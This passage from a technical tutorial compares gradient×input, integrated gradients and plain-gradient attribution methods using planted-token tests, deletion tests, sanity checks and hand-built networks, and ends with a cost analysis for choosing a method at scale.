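The altered copies made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token rules, the researchers also put one of the tokens into some ordinary examples without changing their labels, so the model couldn't predict the label from that token alone.

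Before looking at any scores, they checked what the model had learned. On a test set where every example followed the rule, the retrained models got at least 99.7% right, which shows they had learned it. Models trained on the original data got 50%, so no other words in those examples predicted the label. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell by at most 0.6 points. If your model doesn't learn the rule, you can't judge the attribution method by a poor ranking.

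The table shows precision, the share of planted tokens that a method ranked first (for the single-token rule) or in the top two (for the other rules). Gradient×input and IG use the signed sum, and the target is the logit.

| Data and rule | LSTM: gradient×input | LSTM: IG, zero baseline | LSTM: plain gradient, L2 | BERT: gradient×input | BERT: IG, mask-token baseline | BERT: plain gradient, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
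| SST-2, single token | 1.00 | 1.00 | .95 | .29 | .71 | .99 |
| SST-2, in context | .76 | .72 | .50 | .58 | .58 | .99 |
| SST-2, ordered pair | .92 | .83 | .51 | .31 | .71 | 1.00 |
| IMDB, single token | 1.00 | .99 | 1.00 | .59 | .99 | .99 |
| IMDB, in context | .35 | .67 | .50 | .35 | .62 | .87 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | .81 | .80 | .52 | .50 | .61 | .96 |
| Toxicity, single token | 1.00 | 1.00 | .37 | .41 | .69 | .99 |
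| Toxicity, in context | .68 | .95 | .54 | .43 | .50 | .99 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | .88 | .95 | .56 | .47 | .47 | 1.00 |

The ranking of the methods reverses between the two models. On the LSTM, gradient×input always found the single token, while the plain gradient did badly on most of the tests. On BERT, gradient×input found that token in 29 to 59% of cases, and the plain gradient was nearly perfect.

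Success on an easy rule doesn't carry over to a harder one either. On IMDB, gradient×input on the LSTM dropped from 1.00 to .35 when the rule needed a second token. A planted test should therefore include at least one rule with two tokens. It also helps to record how far down the ranking you must go to find both. On one toxicity test, two versions of the plain gradient had similar precision (.56 and .60), but finding both tokens meant going down 13 places on average with one version and 21 with the other.

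On the LSTM, IG averaged .88 and gradient×input .82. Gradient×input led slightly in four of the nine tests, and IG led in three, two by a wide margin. Raising the number of IG steps from 100 to 1,000 changed almost nothing.

The table omits IG with a zero baseline on BERT because its precision was identical to that of gradient×input in all nine tests, with either number of steps. BERT's first normalization layer would explain this if the researchers took the gradient before that layer. The layer cancels any scaling of the input, so every integration step would rank the tokens in the same order. A baseline of BERT's mask tokens avoids the problem and raised the average from .44 to .65, while a baseline of padding tokens lowered it to .36. When the target was the probability instead of the logit, even the mask-token baseline averaged only .43 with 100 steps.

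Aggregation mattered as much as the method. Taking the mean of its components instead of their L2 norm cut the plain gradient's average on BERT from .98 to .42. The normalization layer could explain this too, because it subtracts each embedding's mean, which forces the components of the gradient at its input to add up to zero. But the mean also did badly on the LSTM, so this can't be the whole explanation.

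Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm of the plain gradient for finding simple token shortcuts in BERT. They didn't test gradient×input with the L2 norm, which did best in the comparison by Atanasova and colleagues. On your own model, you can compute all of these versions from one backward pass and keep whichever finds the planted tokens.

Their results come from one training run per model, and a planted rule is stronger and cleaner than most things a model learns from text. The test also uses a retrained copy, not the model you will use. It is therefore more useful for rejecting a method than for confirming that it works. A method that can't find a token that fully determines the label is unlikely to find *Dana*, which only shifts the odds.

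### A deletion test

A deletion test checks the attribution scores against what your own model learned. It compares how much the target score drops when you mask the top-scored tokens with how much it drops when you mask the same number of random tokens. The attribution scores fail if the two drops are about the same, or if a different attribution method does better when you delete tokens instead of masking them. Even a clear result needs careful interpretation.

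**Masked inputs are unlike the training data.** To address this, Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 to remove the top-scored features from the training data as well, retrain, and measure how much accuracy falls. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues repeated this on three small image datasets in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, removing 90% of the features. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and IG all did worse than random removal.

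**Signed scores can mislead.** Cai and colleagues traced much of that odd result to the sign. A feature can have a negative score for the correct class because it is more typical of another class, yet still help identify the correct one. If you remove the highest-scored features first, the negative ones remain, and the retrained model learns from them. When the researchers instead retrained on only the highest-scored features, IG came first on all three datasets.

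The argument depends on retraining, so a deletion test without retraining can still remove the most positive words first. If you rank words by absolute score instead, the test should measure the absolute change in the model's output.

Full retraining is expensive, so Cai and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only the final classification layer, on 10% of the training data. Combined with a tenth of the training epochs, this is about 100 times faster. They measured accuracy after keeping the top-scored features and after removing them, and took the area between the two curves. Higher is better, and random scores should get about zero. On ImageNet, the results were:

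| Scores | ResNet-50 | Swin-T (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient×input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| IG | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| IG with noise added along the path | 30.07 | 30.05 |

On ResNet-50, gradient×input gets 61% of IG's score. On the transformer, both are close to random, and adding noise fixes IG completely. Cai and colleagues suggest that IG's path may run through a long flat region, or that the effects of interacting features may cancel along it. Their example of cancellation is $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ with both inputs at 1. The two inputs are equal everywhere on the straight line from zero, so the gradient is always zero and IG gives both a score of 0, even though setting either one to zero would change the output from 0 to 1.

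**The amount of text kept can decide the result.** In a soft deletion test, each word's score is its probability of staying in the text. Huang and Chan found that on IMDB reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, gradient×input 19 and IG 18. Random scores then got the best sufficiency (0.132, compared with 0.086 for gradient×input and 0.089 for IG) because they left more of the review in the input.

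They correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of the text. For example, three words with scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 have an average 37% chance of staying. Taking square roots gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which raises the average to 53% without changing the ranking. A simpler safeguard is to create the random scores by shuffling the method's own scores among the words, which leaves the expected number of words kept unchanged. In an ordinary deletion test, masking the same number of tokens for every method is enough.

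Even with the correction, most methods beat random scores on SST-2 with Llama only when the share was above about half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs that much context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order, so it is worth testing several shares rather than one.

### Random weights and shifted inputs

Scores that explain a model should change if the model's weights change. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele) lists this among the basic sanity checks, citing Adebayo et al. (2018). You can run it by copying the model, keeping the embeddings, giving the other layers random weights, and recomputing the scores on the same inputs. If the two rankings are still very similar, most of the ranking comes from the input.

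With gradient×input, the trained model's scores will always somewhat resemble those of a randomized copy, because inputs of zero always score zero and an embedding with a large norm tends to produce large products with any gradient. A second randomized copy shows how much similarity to expect. If the trained model's scores resemble a random copy's as closely as two random copies' scores resemble each other, training has had no visible effect on the scores. The comparison should use absolute scores, because the signs in a random network are arbitrary. In the LSTM on film reviews, random and trained weights gave nearly the same agreement with humans, which suggests that this failure can happen in practice.

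The other check, which Kindermans and colleagues described in 2017, adds a constant to the inputs. Suppose the first layer computes $Wx + b$. If you add $c$ to every input vector and replace the bias $b$ with $b - Wc$, the network's outputs and gradients don't change. But each gradient×input score changes by $c_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$.

The earlier linear example, $f = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + 1$ with inputs 2 and 1, has scores of 6 and −2. If we add 10 to both inputs and change the constant to −9, the output is still 5, but the scores become 36 and −22.

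IG also gives 36 and −22 if its baseline stays at zero. If the baseline moves to (10, 10) along with the inputs, IG gives 6 and −2 as before. For IG, the check therefore tests the choice of baseline, and adding integration steps won't fix a failure. Gradient×input fails whenever a shifted input has a nonzero gradient, so it is more useful to measure how much the ranking changes.

Shifts like this are common with images and tables, where one program subtracts the average and another doesn't, but rare with word embeddings. For text, a more practical test is to replace $x$ with $x - x'$ in the product, where $x'$ is the average embedding, and see whether the top tokens change. You can reuse the gradient you already have. If the top tokens change, the explanation depends on the reference point, so any report of the scores should include it.

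### Models with known correct scores

Researchers have also built networks and datasets in which they know what the scores should be. These show what particular failures look like, but they don't replace tests on your own model.

Rao and colleagues arranged photographs in 2×2 grids and gave each photograph its own classification head, so the other three couldn't affect its result. Gradient×input and IG both did almost perfectly, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. When an ordinary network processed the whole grid, both did poorly at the pixel level, with positive scores falling outside the photograph of the target class nearly as often as inside it. Some of those outside scores may be correct, since the network could have used features from the other photographs. Both methods easily give zero to disconnected inputs, so that result is little evidence of how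 well they rank connected ones.

Blurring the finished maps, which needs no extra gradients, helped IG on both networks in the main experiments. It helped gradient×input on VGG11, but not on ResNet-18 or on a VGG11 with batch normalization, which centres activations around zero. Rao and colleagues suggest that this centring scrambles the signs of the contributions and moves information into the biases, which gradient×input leaves out.

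In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) made three tables of artificial data with 20 features, of which only five or six affected the label. The rank correlations below compare each method's scores with the correct ones. "Noise" is the share of the total score that went to irrelevant features. IG used 50 steps.

| Task | Rank correlation: gradient×input | IG | AGOP-IxG | Noise: gradient×input | IG | AGOP-IxG |
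|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | .521 | .559 | .707 | 30% | 25% | 7% |
| Nonlinear | .400 | .403 | .516 | 46% | 45% | 24% |
| Interactions | .431 | .432 | .534 | 54% | 53% | 40% |

On the two harder tasks, IG gained almost nothing over gradient×input, although it took about two seconds per test set, compared with a hundredth of a second for gradient×input. AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, did better than both by filtering the gradient. It averages the products of every pair of gradient components over the training data to form a matrix $M$, and drops its weakest directions. It then uses $gM$ in place of the gradient $g$. Explaining a new row still takes one backward pass, but because the filter is computed from the training data, it could suppress a feature that matters only in the new row.

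The "correct" scores in this test need some caution because they describe the function that generated the labels, not the trained network. The network fitted every training label, including the random errors that Katakam added, so it may have used some irrelevant features. On the two harder tasks, the correct scores are also the input times the gradient of the true function, which should favour gradient×input. On two real datasets, the five methods in the study differed by less than 2% in a retraining test.

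*WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) uses 14 networks whose weights were set by hand, so there is no doubt about what each network uses. Each one detects a single chemical pattern in a molecule, with no errors on millions of molecules. An attribution method counts as perfect on a pattern if it ranks every atom of the pattern above every other atom in each molecule tested.

The result depends on the last step of the network. In one version, the output levels off at exactly 1 for any molecule with the pattern, so gradient×input was perfect on none of the 14 patterns, while IG was perfect on 11. Another version takes a maximum over the atoms, and each method was perfect on only one pattern. When a molecule contains the pattern twice, the maximum passes the gradient to only one copy.

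IG's mistakes in the first version are instructive because more steps wouldn't remove them. For one pattern, IG ranked some atoms wrongly in about 15% of molecules. That network has a unit that detects a nitrogen atom with four carbon neighbours. Each neighbour sends a message made by multiplying three inputs, so when IG scales all the inputs by $\alpha$, the message becomes $\alpha^3$. The unit adds the four messages and subtracts 3:

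$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3)$$

The unit stays off until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.91. At 0.97 it is partly on, at 0.65, and strengthening any of the four carbons would raise that value. One of those carbons isn't part of the pattern. Removing it from the real molecule makes no difference, because another unit handles nitrogen atoms with three carbons. But IG includes the gradients from around 0.97, so it gives this carbon a higher score than some atoms that are in the pattern.

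Matuszek and colleagues also built two networks that make identical predictions for the same pattern, but one passes redundant messages between atoms. IG was perfect on the network without redundant messages and spread its scores over irrelevant atoms on the other. They warn against using their benchmark to declare one method better than another, since hand-built networks can't show how often trained ones fail in these ways. The results are useful in practice for diagnosis. If gradient×input scores are close to zero throughout an input, saturation may be the cause, and IG is worth trying. If IG assigns importance to a token that has no effect when you mask it, the integration path may be the cause.

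### Deciding what to run on a million inputs

If you need scores for a million texts of 500 tokens each, at 3 units of compute per gradient, gradient×input takes 3 million units and 50-step IG takes 150 million. Before choosing between them, you can run IG on a random sample of 200 texts. This takes 30,000 units, which adds only 1% to the compute for gradient×input.

The test uses the same target score, aggregation rule and zero baseline for both methods, so that only the number of gradients differs. For each text, it compares the two rankings and records whether the top-scored token is the same. The model then runs on the intact text and on three masked copies, one without gradient×input's top token, one without IG's, and one without a random token. Three more passes mask five tokens at once, using each method's top five and then five random ones, to cover cases where words affect the score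 only in combination. The seven passes come to 1,400 units for the whole sample.

Agreement between the two methods doesn't show that their scores are right. On Bastings and colleagues' BERT models, IG with a zero baseline and gradient×input found the planted tokens equally often, but both missed most of them on short reviews with the single-token rule. The random token is included to detect cases where both methods fail.

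In an example with invented counts, the two methods choose the same top token in 130 of the 200 texts. In 121 of those, masking that token lowers the target score more than masking a random token does, so the scores do help identify tokens that affect the output. In the other 70 texts, masking IG's choice has the larger effect 52 times and masking gradient×input's choice 18 times. If the methods were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than once in a thousand samples. Gradient×input picks the token with the smaller effect in about a quarter of all the texts.

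The next step is to look for a method that uses between 3 million and 150 million units. A single gradient at the midpoint takes as many units as gradient×input, and gradients at five midpoints take 15 million for the full job. Trying both on the sample takes 3,600 units. If five steps give the same top token as 50 steps in 190 of the 200 texts, five steps are enough here.

| Result on the sample | What to run on everything |
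|---|---|
| The methods mostly agree, and their top tokens matter much more than random ones | Gradient×input |
| They often disagree, and masking favours gradient×input or neither | Gradient×input |
| They often disagree, masking favours IG, and a few steps reproduce its choices | IG with that number of steps |
| The same, but a few steps don't reproduce its choices | 50-step IG, if the use justifies the cost |
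| Neither method's top tokens matter more than random ones | Neither; try another aggregation rule, a corrected backward pass or masking |

The cut-offs are judgement calls. Agreement on the top token in nine texts out of ten is a reasonable meaning of "mostly agree", and a two-to-one split among at least 40 disagreements is a reasonable sign that masking favours one method. The right level depends on the use. A wrong top word in a quarter of the texts may do little harm to a list of the words that matter most often across a million reviews, if the errors are scattered, but that error rate is too high for explanations shown to people whose loan applications were refused.

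If 50-step IG is better but takes too much compute to run on every text, you may be able to run it only on the texts that need it. One extra forward pass on the zero input gives the completeness gap for gradient×input, which raises the compute for the full job to at most 4 million units. You can check on the sample whether a large gap goes with the disagreements where IG does better. If it does, and a tenth of the texts have a large gap, running IG on those adds 15 million units.
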